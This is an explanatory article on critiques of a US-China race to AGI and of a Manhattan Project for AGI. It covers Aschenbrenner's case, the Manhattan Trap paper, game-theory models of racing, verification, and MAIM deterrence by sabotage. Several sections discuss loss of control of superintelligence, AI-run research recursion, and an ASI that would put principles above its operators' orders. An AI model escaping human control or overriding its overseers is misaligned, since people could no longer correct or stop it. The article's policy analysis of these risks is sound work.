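# Critiques of the AGI race and of a Manhattan Project for AGI

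## The argument for racing and the proposal for a national AGI project

An AGI race is a contest in which states, here the United States and China, speed up AI development to reach artificial general intelligence or superintelligence first. One proposed way to win it is a Manhattan Project for AGI, a centralised and secured national programme led by the state and modelled on the one that built the atomic bomb. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former researcher at the AI company OpenAI, made the best-known case for both in June 2024. Five months later, a commission that advises the US Congress recommended a similar programme. Critics have since argued that such a race would defeat its own purpose and leave the United States less safe.

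Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most cognitive work at least as well as skilled people. Superintelligence (ASI) is AI far better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. A decisive military advantage is a lead so large that rivals, even nuclear-armed ones, could no longer defend themselves or deter attack. Loss of control means people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their intentions. Aschenbrenner calls this danger "rogue superintelligence".

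### Aschenbrenner's case for racing

Aschenbrenner worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how people could control AI systems smarter than themselves. He then founded an investment firm focused on AGI. Axios cautioned in *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) that his 165-page essay, *Situational Awareness*, relies on a good deal of speculation. The essay's case for racing is in the chapter *The Free World Must Prevail* and starts from a claim about weapons.

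Aschenbrenner expects AI systems to take over AI research and improve their successors very quickly, which he calls the intelligence explosion. Whoever emerged from it with superintelligence could use billions of automated scientists to develop military technology and make a century of progress in under a decade. He compares this advantage to that of the American-led coalition in the Gulf War of 1991, which had a technological lead of 20 to 30 years over an Iraqi army of similar size and won the ground war in 100 hours. The coalition had 292 dead and lost 31 tanks, while Iraq had 20,000 to 50,000 dead and lost more than 3,000 tanks. He argues that if superintelligence produces ten years of progress in each calendar year, a lead of two or three years would create as wide a gap as the one in Iraq, and that a few months might be enough if the intelligence explosion is very fast.

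Iraq had no nuclear weapons, though, and the coalition's troops already had their superior equipment in the field. To extend the argument to a nuclear-armed rival, Aschenbrenner suggests sensors that could find the quietest submarines, mouse-sized drones that could sabotage missile forces, and robot factories that could produce thousands of interceptors for every incoming missile. These are conjectures about what superintelligence might invent and how soon industry could build it. He concedes that nobody knows the limits of science or what might slow progress, but thinks superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage even without "godlike" advances. Some critics accept this premise and use it to argue against racing.

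The argument also holds that China can compete. In 2024, many people in the field thought American export controls on chips had ruled this out. Aschenbrenner replied that China could already make chips at the 7-nanometre level, the generation of Nvidia's A100, and that Huawei's Ascend 910B gave perhaps a third to a half as much performance for the money as an equivalent Nvidia chip. Chip fabrication is a small part of the cost of a data centre, so he thought China could absorb the extra expense. He expected electricity to be a tighter constraint than chips. He estimated that a future trillion-dollar computing cluster would need 100 gigawatts, and China had added about as much generating capacity in a decade as the United States has in total.

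He expected American laboratories to stay well ahead on algorithms by default, an advantage equivalent to having a computing cluster ten or even a hundred times larger. But he judged their security so poor that China could steal the methods, or skip the research by stealing the weights (the file of numbers that makes up a trained model). In his view, the American lead therefore depends more on the laboratories' security than on their speed, and his most urgent recommendation is to tighten that security. This part of his argument also depends on China entering the race. He writes of what will happen "if and when" the Chinese Communist Party wakes up to AGI, and it is disputed whether China's leaders are racing toward it.

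Aschenbrenner considers a Chinese victory intolerable because it might be permanent. Past dictatorships fell to coups and revolts, but a ruler with robotic police, lie detection that rarely fails and an army programmed to obey would have little to fear from either.

He thinks a neck-and-neck race is the most dangerous situation, because each side would abandon caution for fear of the other. His answer is a "healthy lead", one large enough that the leader can slow down. An alliance of democracies that is two years ahead can "cash in" part of the margin by holding back for six months during the intelligence explosion, for example, or by moving much of its computing power to alignment research (work on making AI systems do what people intend). With a two-month lead, it would have no margin to use. The figures are illustrative and don't come from a model. The argument also relies on assumptions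 he does not establish, including that the leader would know how large its lead was and would choose to use it for safety. If months can decide a war, the people in charge will be reluctant to give any up.

Aschenbrenner calls the obvious alternative, a treaty, "fanciful", because governments that took AGI seriously enough to fear it would also see that they might never catch up if they fell behind. He also argues that a treaty would be vulnerable to breakout, in which one party suddenly or secretly pursues what the agreement forbids. Arms control in the 1980s was stable, he argues, because both superpowers kept thousands of warheads after the cuts, so a cheat who built some more gained little. A world with no nuclear weapons would be unstable, since the first cheat would gain a decisive advantage. An AI agreement around the time of superintelligence would be similarly unstable, because a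 short crash programme could put the cheat too far ahead to catch. He does not examine how well each side could monitor the other's data centres, though the treaty's fragility would depend on it.

He does want an agreement once it is clear that the United States will win decisively. He thinks it should then offer China and other adversaries a promise not to interfere in their affairs and a share of the peaceful benefits, in return for safety norms and a ban on proliferation. His precedent is the nuclear order after 1945, which American power upheld. He acknowledges that, for a limited period before the leader's advantage becomes permanent, everyone else will have a strong incentive to disable its computing clusters, and he expects the temptation to strike first to be "tremendous".

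### Why a state project

These arguments do not show that the government should build AGI itself. Aschenbrenner makes that argument in a separate chapter, *The Project*, mainly as a forecast: "my main claim is not normative, but descriptive". He compares the change he expects in the government's attitude to March 2020, when it ignored Covid for weeks and then spent more than a tenth of GDP on it. He predicted that frightening demonstrations of AI would change minds in Washington around 2026 or 2027. By 2027 or 2028, the leading laboratories would have merged, more or less voluntarily, and a few hundred core researchers would be working at a secure site. He expected superintelligence by 2030.

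He also thinks the state should take charge, although he would otherwise "almost never" favour heavy government involvement in technology. His main reason is espionage. He says no private company could hold out against the full effort of Chinese intelligence, and that this alone might be enough to require a government project. He also argues that a chief executive in sole control of superintelligence could overthrow the government, whereas courts, legislatures and officers who refuse illegal orders have restrained American military power for centuries. He expects commercial rivalry to push companies through the intelligence explosion without a pause, and regulation to move too slowly to stop them. He admits that he is not confident a government project would handle these decisions competently, but he thinks the alternative is worse.

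He proposes a looser arrangement than the name suggests, similar to the Pentagon's relations with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. It might be a joint venture of cloud providers, AI laboratories and the government, and the Senate would confirm its senior officials.

The original Manhattan Project was the secret American wartime programme, with British and Canadian help, that produced the first atomic bombs in 1945. It appeals as a precedent because the government started late and still built the bomb first, by concentrating scientists and money on one goal in secret. Aschenbrenner stresses that after Einstein's letter to President Roosevelt in 1939, the physicist Enrico Fermi received only $6,000 for his research, and that the full effort did not begin until December 1941. The project's scale is also part of its appeal. The New Atlantis, in *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial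 General Intelligence*, repeats his figure that the project cost 0.4 percent of GDP at its peak, equal to about $100 billion a year today. The magazine also notes that this is roughly the yearly investment committed to Stargate, a private data-centre venture, so companies may no longer need government money.

The claim that the United States should race is separate from the claim that it should do so through one state-led project, though people who discuss these chapters often treat them as one. The case for racing rests on decisive military advantage and the nature of the Chinese regime, while the case for a single project rests on spies, the chain of command and commercial incentives. Much of the case for a single project would stand if China did not exist. A government can try to win the race by leaving companies alone and buying what they make, and it could also take over frontier AI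 to slow it down. An objection to centralisation therefore does not answer the argument for speed, and the critics differ in which of the two they attack.

### The Commission's recommendation

The proposal reached Congress on 19 November 2024 in the annual report of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission. Congress created the Commission in 2000 to report on the security implications of trade with China. According to the *2024 Report to Congress* (2024), all 12 members voted to approve the report, and the AGI programme was listed first among the ten of its 32 recommendations that they considered most important.

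The chapter *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024) recommends that Congress set up and fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI and acquire it. The Commission defined AGI as systems that are at least as good as people in every cognitive domain and "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". The second part of that definition is much closer to superintelligence than to what most people mean by AGI.

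The specific measures are more modest than the headline recommendation. The Commission asked Congress to give the executive branch multiyear contracting authority, with funding, for leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. It also asked for a "DX rating" for items in the AI supply chain, the top grade in the system that gives defence orders priority with suppliers. The recommendation does not mention a central laboratory, a merger of companies or a secret site. The chapter's key findings on AI describe China as pursuing advanced models and military uses with mixed success, but do not mention a Chinese programme to build AGI.

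*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) presents a year's work on how to set up and secure a more literal Manhattan Project, and cites both Aschenbrenner and the Commission. It holds that Chinese intelligence has almost certainly penetrated every leading American laboratory, which would make security the first task of any national effort.

### What became of the proposal

As of early December 2026, the United States has no publicly known state-run project to build AGI. The government describes AI development as a race but has left the work to companies. Aschenbrenner predicted a government project by 2028, so his forecast could still prove correct.

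The White House's July 2025 plan, *America's AI Action Plan*, opened with a statement from President Trump that the country must achieve "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". Its three pillars are faster innovation, AI infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. The plan did not set up a national AGI programme, and GovCIO Media's *White House Unveils AI Action Plan to Secure Global Dominance* described its approach to innovation as speeding up the private sector.

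Trump's executive order of 24 November 2025, *Launching the Genesis Mission*, called for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project" but did not mention AGI or superintelligence. It put the Department of Energy, which descends from the Manhattan Project, in charge of building a computing platform on which researchers can train scientific models on federal data and run AI agents that test hypotheses, in fields such as fusion, biotechnology, critical materials and semiconductors. The Department of Energy (2025) said the aim was to double the productivity of American science and engineering within a decade. By July 2026 federal agencies had committed more than $5 billion to 278 projects, as Stan reported in *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research* (2026). The Manhattan Project's peak annual share of GDP would equal about twenty times that sum today.

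The armed forces have also signed many contracts rather than starting a single project. In May 2026 the Department of War agreed with eight AI companies to run their systems on its classified networks, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on AI in national security. When officials tried to expand the government's role, opponents used the race as an argument against it. R&D World reported that Trump dropped an order on 21 May, hours before he was to sign it, after Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and the investor David Sacks told him that its 90-day government review of new models would slow American laboratories against China. The version he later signed made review voluntary and capped it at 30 days. R&D World also noted that Trump had said his team would "look into" a public ownership stake in AI companies, which would still fall far short of a national laboratory.

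On 13 September 2026, a day after Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, called for the industry to slow down, reporters in Ireland asked President Trump whether it should. He answered that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins", as Superville and Tang reported in *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026). He conceded that some regulation might be needed but named none, and he blamed the warnings on "negative forces". In remarks that Chitwood reported in *Trump Says the Only AI Guardrail Needed* (2026), he said the only guardrail required was "a strong and smart president". Trump spoke of keeping the lead, whereas Aschenbrenner wanted one partly so that the United States could use some of it to work on safety.

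The vocabulary has since become confusing, because on 29 September Trump signed an order replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in government use, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on "the Era of Super Intelligence". The official site *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives* says that the country is in a race for Super Intelligence and intends to win it, but it uses the phrase for AI in general, including school programmes, and announces no project to build ASI. Early in October Trump named a four-member "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its members include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026). *Trump unveils 'Super Intelligence Force' as US races ahead in AI* (Gulf News,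 2026) gives its task as coordinating Washington's AI efforts.

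## The Manhattan Trap: why racing may defeat its own purpose

Aschenbrenner's case for racing depends on superintelligence being powerful enough to defeat a nuclear-armed state. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept that premise and argue that such power would make a race more dangerous for the United States than mutual restraint. Corin Katzke works at the research group Convergence Analysis and Gideon Futerman at the University of Oxford. Their paper came out in December 2024, a month after the Commission's report.

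"The Manhattan Trap" is an internal critique. It accepts the assumptions of those who support a race, for the sake of argument, and works out what else would follow. It says the argument for racing needs two assumptions: that artificial superintelligence (ASI) would give its first developer a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational, put their own survival first and understand what ASI could do. If ASI gave no such advantage, a state could lose the race and stay safe. If states did not understand ASI, they would have no reason to race for it.

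The military assumption is demanding because it requires ASI to bring a very sudden leap in military power. Rivals could match a gradual gain, or see it coming and interfere. A reader who doubts that the leap would be so sudden can reject the paper's argument, but also loses Aschenbrenner's main reason for racing. The critique does not apply to seeking a US lead in AI for economic reasons, and Katzke and Futerman treat the pursuit of a general technological lead as a separate policy.

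### War, loss of control and power at home

Nuclear-armed states are reluctant to attack one another because each expects the other to have enough weapons left after a first strike to retaliate. China and Russia would lose that protection if an American ASI could find and destroy their nuclear weapons. Katzke and Futerman argue that either state could rationally attack American data centres and chip factories before the project was finished. The attacker might use cyberattacks, conventional weapons or even small nuclear weapons, and bet that the United States would keep the war limited rather than risk its own cities.

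"The Manhattan Trap" offers thin evidence that states would attack a rival to stop it from building AGI. It cites war games by Ross Gruetzemacher and colleagues in which states that had fallen behind regularly went to war, but the players did not face the losses of a real war. American companies are openly trying to build AGI, and China has not attacked their data centres. China may doubt that AGI would give a decisive advantage, expect to keep up, or think there is still plenty of time.

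A rival could also steal the work. Soviet spies got key information out of the original Manhattan Project, and a modern spy might need only the model's weights. If secrets leak, China can keep pace and the American lead disappears, but if security holds, China has more reason to attack because it cannot catch up by theft. Aschenbrenner's most urgent recommendation was tighter security, which on this argument would make war more likely. Concentrating the work at one secure site would also make it easier to destroy in a single attack.

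Katzke and Futerman see only three conditions under which the United States could race without a serious risk of war:

- China has not realised what ASI could do. In that case, they reply, China is not racing and the United States has nobody to beat.
- The United States hides how close it is. They think this unlikely, because electricity use, construction, supply chains and the activity of researchers would give the project away.
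- China thinks it has a good enough chance of winning to leave American data centres alone. That would require a very close race, with none of the "healthy lead" that Aschenbrenner wanted to spend on safety.

"The Manhattan Trap" dismisses the first condition too quickly. Aschenbrenner expects China to start taking AGI seriously later, and a government that agreed with him might try to build it before then.

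The second danger is loss of control. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely it is, and argue only that the danger is greater if the racers' own assumption of a decisive advantage is correct. A system that could defeat a superpower's armed forces would also threaten the state that built it if that state lost control. A decisive advantage also implies very fast progress, since the system would have to outclass rival AI systems as well as existing armies. Methods for controlling weaker systems might then fail, with little time to develop new ones, and a race would draw money and researchers away from that work. Katzke and Futerman say in their summary that the risk is high, but their argument shows only that it is higher than it would be if progress were slow.

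The remaining danger is that whoever controlled a decisive weapon could use it against their own country as well as against China, which would make a coup much easier. Aschenbrenner wanted the state in charge partly to keep this power from a company's chief executive, but Katzke and Futerman reply that a project leader or a part of the security establishment would hold the same power under a state project. They want an ASI to put constitutional principles above its operators' orders, much as soldiers should refuse illegal orders, and they doubt that anyone could settle those principles in a fast and secret programme. Much of this problem would remain if countries built ASI slowly and together, though racing adds haste and secrecy.

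### The prisoner's dilemma and the trust dilemma

A government could accept that all three dangers are real and still think it must race because its rival will. Whether it would be right depends on which game the two countries are playing.

In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both would prefer mutual restraint to mutual defection. In an AGI race with this structure, the United States gains by racing if China holds back, and loses less by racing if China races too. The same is true for China, so both race. Trust does not help, because a state certain that its rival would hold back would still race.

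Katzke and Futerman think the dangers of ASI put the United States and China in a trust dilemma, which game theorists also call a stag hunt. In a trust dilemma, each side prefers to hold back if the other does, but prefers to race if the other races. If both are holding back or both are racing, neither can gain by changing course alone, so both outcomes are Nash equilibria. The two sides would rather both hold back, so each mainly needs to be confident that the other will.

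They illustrate the game with payoffs of 10 to each state if both hold back and 1 to each if both race. A state that races alone gets 2, and a state that abstains alone gets 0. (Their table prints the last two payoffs in the reverse of the usual order, but their definition of a trust dilemma requires this reading.)

They do not calculate how confident a state would need to be that its rival will hold back, but the answer follows from these numbers. Suppose a state thinks its rival will hold back with probability p. If it also holds back, its expected payoff is 10p, since it gets 10 if the rival holds back and 0 if the rival races. If it races, its expected payoff is 2p + (1 − p), since it gets 2 if the rival holds back and 1 if the rival races. Holding back is better for any p above 1/9, so a state could do better by keeping the agreement even if it thought its rival would probably cheat.

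That result depends heavily on the payoff for racing alone. If the lone racer gets 9 instead of 2, a state needs to be more than 1/2 confident that its rival will hold back before it does the same. If the lone racer gets more than 10, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma and no amount of confidence is enough. Supporters of a race would put this payoff high, because they expect the lone racer to gain a decisive advantage. Katzke and Futerman put it low because they expect war, loss of control or tyranny to spoil the victory, but they do not estimate how likely any of these is.

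In another example from the same paper, the United States is about to build ASI and believes there is a 10 percent chance it would lose control of it. It also believes that if it does not build ASI, there is a 20 percent chance that China will, which it considers just as bad as losing control. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that a state concerned only with its survival would build. It would hold back only if it were more than 90 percent confident that China would not build ASI, a much stricter requirement than in the previous example.

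The table compares the three cases on one scale. In the last column, a safe outcome counts as 10 and a disaster as 0, so building with a 10 percent risk of disaster has an expected value of 9 whatever China does. The confidence levels and the payoffs in the last two columns are calculated from the paper's examples, not quoted from it.

| Payoff to a state | Payoffs in the paper | Same, but racing alone is worth 9 | The 10 percent example |
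|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| It races alone | 2 | 9 | 9 |
| Both race | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| It abstains alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Confidence needed in the rival | above 11% | above 50% | above 90% |

Katzke and Futerman say that the confidence a state needs falls as the gap between mutual restraint and mutual racing widens, and conclude that verification could be "far from perfect". The first claim is true only if the payoff for racing alone stays the same. In the first two columns, the gap is the same, but the confidence needed rises from 11 to 50 percent. They could fairly answer that the 10 percent example leaves out war and the danger to democracy. If those brought the total risk of building to 40 percent, 60 percent confidence would be enough. But a government would need an estimate of that total before it could use the argument to decide how good verification must be.

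### When the race is a prisoner's dilemma

Later models try to identify when each of the two games applies. One comes from RAND, an American research organisation that advises on security policy. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries that each choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that neglects safety. In this model, one of them is certain to build AGI, so restraint means going more slowly, whereas Katzke and Futerman want states not to build ASI.

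The model has four quantities. A is the value of getting AGI first, and B is the value of getting it second. If only one country accelerates, the slower one still comes first with probability x, which is between 0 and 0.5. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of coming first. Finally, c is the harm to both countries if either accelerates, and it represents risks such as misuse, loss of control and war.

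A country that accelerates alone therefore raises its chance of winning by 0.5 − x and gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) on average. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if this gain exceeds c, and a trust dilemma, a type of coordination game, if c is larger.

For example, if A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.3, the gain from accelerating alone is 0.2 × 8, or 1.6. If both countries keep to the baseline, each can expect 6, while a country that accelerates alone can expect 7.6 − c. If c is 1, that country can expect 6.6 and has a reason to defect. If c is 3, it can expect only 4.6 and is better off holding back if its rival does.

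In the coordination game, the confidence a country needs in its rival equals the gain divided by c. When c is 3, that is 1.6/3, or about 53 percent. To lower it to the 11 percent implied by Katzke and Futerman's payoffs, c would have to be 14.4, more than the whole value of coming first. That isn't absurd if c includes the loss from human extinction, but a government would have to believe c is that large.

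Abraham and colleagues also consider a game with many rounds, with a chance that AGI arrives in each. Even if a single round would be a prisoner's dilemma, cooperation can last when AGI is unlikely to arrive soon and both countries are better off in the meantime if they both develop steadily than if they both accelerate. Each country then has something to lose if the other retaliates for cheating. The threat of retaliation is a weaker deterrent when AGI is likely to arrive in the next round, which gives some support to Aschenbrenner's view that treaties would be unstable around the time of superintelligence. The threat also works only if countries can detect cheating.

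The RAND model assumes that both countries have the same payoffs and information, and that c is the same whether one country accelerates or both do. These are large simplifications, and the model does not determine which game the United States and China are in. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), also from RAND, starts from a single-round prisoner's dilemma and finds that both sides would choose sabotage, though cooperation would bring the most economic growth.

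*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert et al., 2026) models a moratorium on ASI. Two of its seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for such a moratorium. In the model, two states each choose to race or pause. A state that races and wins has a 15 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers. Pausing is slower but carries no such risk. The "pause" is cautious development, because even when both states pause, one eventually wins safely. This makes pausing look better than it would if a moratorium meant giving up the benefits of ASI.

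The authors measure the cost of losing control against the value of a safe win, which they set at 1. Depending on that cost and on how far one state leads, the model has four outcomes:

- In "Preemption", both states race and neither gains by stopping.
- In "Trust", each pauses if the other does and races if the other races.
- In "Safe Harmony", both pause whatever the other does.
- In "Subversion", the leader pauses and the laggard races to overtake it.

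Suppose two states are equal, the loser gets nothing, and technological uncertainty (σ) is 0.1. The lower σ is, the more likely the faster state is to win, and at 0.1 a state that pauses has only about an 18 percent chance of beating one that races. Under the formulas in "The Manhattan Trap," a mutual pause is stable once losing control is about 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. Above about 8.9 times, each state would pause even if its rival raced. With σ at 0.2, the two thresholds drop to about 0.8 and 2.2, because a state that races is less sure to win.

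The RAND model has no outcome like Safe Harmony. In that model, both countries suffer the full harm as soon as either one accelerates, so holding back while the other races achieves nothing. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a state that pauses sometimes wins anyway and prevents the catastrophe, so pausing alone is worthwhile if the catastrophe would be harmful enough.

Their formulas also apply to the lead that Aschenbrenner wants. If σ stays at 0.1, a state might be far enough ahead to have a 73 percent chance of winning when both states make the same choice. That leader would join a mutual pause once the cost of losing control passed about 0.4, but the laggard would do so only above about 2.8. At a cost of 2, equal rivals could sustain a pause, but with unequal rivals the laggard would race and the leader would race in response. On these numbers, an American lead would make China less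 willing to stop.

Roussel and colleagues think governments' estimates of the harm are rising, which would make a moratorium more likely. They cite open letters, opinion polls, the declaration that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park in 2023, and the AI safety institutes that followed. Most of this evidence dates from 2023 and 2024, and little of it shows what leaders would give up to avoid the risk. President Trump dismissed the warnings in September 2026, which is evidence against their view.

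In the LessWrong post *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, Papenhausen (2026) calculates that if doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, the race stops being a prisoner's dilemma once the chance of doom passes 10 percent.

### Could states verify a ban?

If the race is a trust dilemma, a ban on ASI could hold as long as each state had enough confidence in the other. Katzke and Futerman think verification could provide that confidence. They start from a problem that the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman identified in arms control: inspectors must see enough to confirm that a state is complying, but not so much that they learn its military secrets. According to later work by Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, this balance is easiest to achieve when inspectors can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and when the technology is not integrated into the rest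 of the economy and the armed forces.

AI in general fails both tests, and Katzke and Futerman don't expect arms control to work for it. They think an ASI project would pass, because it would need the largest data centres, full of identifiable chips, and satellites could monitor their construction without revealing anything new. States could keep these sites separate from the computers that run military AI, so that inspecting the ASI sites would not expose the military ones. Whistleblowers, outside auditors and monitoring devices on the chips could catch some of what satellites missed.

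The Manhattan Trap suggests that an agreement might depend only partly on verification. If each state knew that the other was rational and saw the dangers, neither would expect the other to cheat, and the fear of war might be enough to enforce the agreement. Abraham and colleagues are less confident. They argue that even states with every reason to cooperate would need reliable ways to share information and check each other's commitments, because in every game they model, a country that expects its rival to accelerate will accelerate too.

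The case for verification also depends on how developers build AI. Katzke and Futerman concede in a footnote that a ban would be harder to police if developers could spread a training run across many smaller sites, or if better algorithms greatly reduced the computing power it needed. Either change would weaken the main signal inspectors would look for. It would also make cheating more attractive, because a state that expected to escape notice would have less reason to fear an attack.

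Another difficulty is that ASI may not come from a separate project. American companies sell their most advanced models to the public while they work on stronger ones. An inspector would have to decide when a commercial product had become a step toward ASI, and a government would have to restrict part of a profitable industry. Katzke and Futerman's claim that ASI is not integrated into the economy fits a secret state programme better than it fits the companies now doing the work.

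All these models also treat each country as a single player with one set of interests. Roussel and colleagues list this as a limitation, and note that an American governing party faces an election every four years and may choose what helps it in the short term. A reader of Papenhausen's post suggested that a leader might also have a more personal motive, because superintelligence might let them escape death from old age and a long delay could shorten their life by decades. Papenhausen replied that most government decision-makers are not yet thinking about that.

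The prospect of power may be the more immediate temptation to race. Katzke and Futerman count the concentration of power among the dangers of racing, and for most citizens it would be one, but the few people who expected to control an ASI might see it as a benefit. War and loss of control would threaten these people too, but if they thought those risks were small, they could face a prisoner's dilemma even where their country as a whole faced a trust dilemma.

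## Superintelligence Strategy: deterrence by sabotage in place of a Manhattan Project

Katzke and Futerman treat the threat of attack on an American superintelligence project as a reason not to race. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) want governments to make the same threat explicit and use it to keep the peace. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI when the paper came out in March 2025. Under their proposal, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), any state that bids for AI dominance can expect its rivals to sabotage its project.

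### The case against a Manhattan Project

"Superintelligence Strategy" describes a fairly literal Manhattan Project. The government would direct AI chips to a compound in the American desert, where top researchers would try to build superintelligence and win a "strategic monopoly", the paper's term for a decisive military advantage. This goes well beyond the Commission's recommendation, which the paper cites.

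Hendrycks and colleagues object to a Manhattan Project for AGI mainly because it depends on China doing nothing. China could easily find the compound by satellite and reach it with missiles. It would be at the mercy of the United States if the project succeeded, and it might perish along with everyone else if the United States lost control of the system. Hendrycks and colleagues think no government would wait to see which of these happened.

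*Superintelligence Strategy* sets out the possibilities in a decision tree. China either sabotages the project or lets it continue, one country or the other pulls ahead, and the leader either keeps control of its AI or loses it. The branches end in escalation, human extinction, or one country crushing the other. Even if the United States stays ahead and keeps control but gets no decisive weapon, the result is escalation, because Beijing would still treat the attempt as hostile. The paper calls extreme escalation the typical outcome but attaches no probabilities to the branches. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, finds the tree too pessimistic. He argues that China would have to take superintelligence seriously enough to risk war before anyone had built it, and that a successful strike would not automatically lead to a wider conflict.

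Hendrycks and colleagues also reject Aschenbrenner's call to secure the laboratories against Chinese intelligence, which they think could take years. At most American AI companies, Chinese nationals make up a double-digit percentage of the researchers, and removing them would send their skills abroad. Superintelligence Strategy settles for security that can stop terrorists and ideologically motivated insiders.

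*Superintelligence Strategy* rejects a voluntary moratorium for different reasons. It argues that armed forces want the capabilities, such as hacking, that would trigger a pause, and that states have no reliable way to verify that others have stopped. Without the threat of force, it argues, states would break any treaty. Its own proposal is closer to a moratorium than this suggests, since the hope is that mutual sabotage would postpone superintelligence. The two differ mostly in how states would enforce the delay.

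The remaining option is to leave companies unrestrained, free to skip testing, sell chips to any buyer and release advanced models openly. Supporters say AI helps defenders more than attackers. Hendrycks and colleagues think it helps attackers more with biological weapons and attacks on infrastructure. Cures take longer to develop than pathogens take to spread, and the operators of power grids and water systems sometimes leave known software flaws unfixed for years.

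### How MAIM would work

The clearest trigger for sabotage is what Hendrycks and colleagues call an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems carry out AI research without people. They imagine one AI that does world-class research at 100 times human speed, copied 10,000 times. Even if this made progress only ten times faster, the developer would do a decade of research in a year. They think a recursion at full speed would probably end in loss of control, and that a state afraid of falling behind might accept a risk of 10% or more that this would happen. By contrast, Arthur Compton, a physicist on the original Manhattan Project, would accept no more than a three-in-a-million chance that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere.

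A rival that detected such a project could respond in stages. It would begin with spying and move on to covert sabotage that slowed the work or spoiled the results. If that failed, it could launch open cyberattacks, then physical attacks, on data centres or their power supply. The last stage would be wider hostilities, including threats against targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues expect physical attacks to be unnecessary and want states to improve their cyber capabilities to avoid them.

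Superintelligence Strategy argues that Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is already the default because states have the motive and the means to sabotage rivals' AI projects. Frontier AI depends on a small number of very large data centres, and no state can currently defend one above ground from hypersonic missiles. Building underground would take three to five times as long and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and rivals could still sabotage the site during construction. Deterrence would therefore require a shared understanding of the situation but not a treaty.

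"Superintelligence Strategy" argues that governments would have to maintain this deterrence. It cites as precedent the 1972 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited missile defences, because a side that could block retaliation might be tempted to strike first. Similarly, states would agree not to fortify their data centres, and would build them far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people. They would tell each other which projects they considered intolerable and how they would respond. Inspections would help them tell a dangerous project from an ordinary commercial service, and an AI inspector might one day examine code on site and report only whether the operator had kept the rules. The authors do not expect the standoff to last for decades, and they hope it will give states a reason to accept verification.

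MAIM resembles nuclear deterrence less than its name suggests. Nuclear deterrence lets each side keep its weapons and threatens retaliation if one of them attacks, whereas under MAIM a state acts before its rival has the capability. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran from developing nuclear weapons. A government would have to act on an estimate of what its rival was about to achieve, and the rival would usually lose a project rather than cities.

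### Competition and nonproliferation

Hendrycks and colleagues do not oppose competition with China. They want the United States to make advanced chips at home so that a crisis over Taiwan could not cut off the supply. They also want it to build drones, adopt AI in its armed forces and make immigration easier for AI scientists. The Center for AI Safety's advocacy arm, CAIS AF, relied on the same strategy when it advised the White House on its AI Action Plan, and spoke of helping the country "stay ahead in the race".

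The other part of the strategy is nonproliferation, which aims to keep dangerous AI from terrorists and small rogue states. Governments would track advanced chips much as they track enriched uranium, with licences for each sale, in-person inspections and firmware that could disable a chip taken to the wrong country. Companies would guard model weights and check the identity of customers seeking access to hazardous capabilities. Superintelligence Strategy argues that China would have its own reasons to cooperate, as the United States and Russia did in securing nuclear material after the Soviet collapse. MAIM also depends on nonproliferation, because the threat of sabotage may not restrain a group that has little to lose.

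Permitted competition is hard to distinguish from a bid for dominance. Hendrycks and Khoja observe that most frontier AI companies are planning for a recursion. A government that simply let its companies compete could therefore end up with the kind of project that MAIM is meant to prevent.

### Would sabotage stop a determined state?

In their April 2025 essay *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy doubt that Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) would work. They point out that a state could rebuild its data centres, move training elsewhere or spread it across many sites. They also list seven features that make nuclear deterrence work, such as a clear trigger and a response that is almost certain to succeed, and judge that MAIM lacks four of them and may lack the other three.

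In *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) points out that developers who discover that someone has corrupted a training run can return to an earlier saved version. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear programme, probably affected only 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have reached. In the tabletop exercises Abecassis describes, players representing the United States and China often sabotaged each other's projects, which slowed both programmes but did not stop them. He acknowledges that this is a limited sample.

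In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, the RAND researchers Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) raise the related objection that a state giving up its project loses about as much as one whose project is destroyed, so it may as well try.

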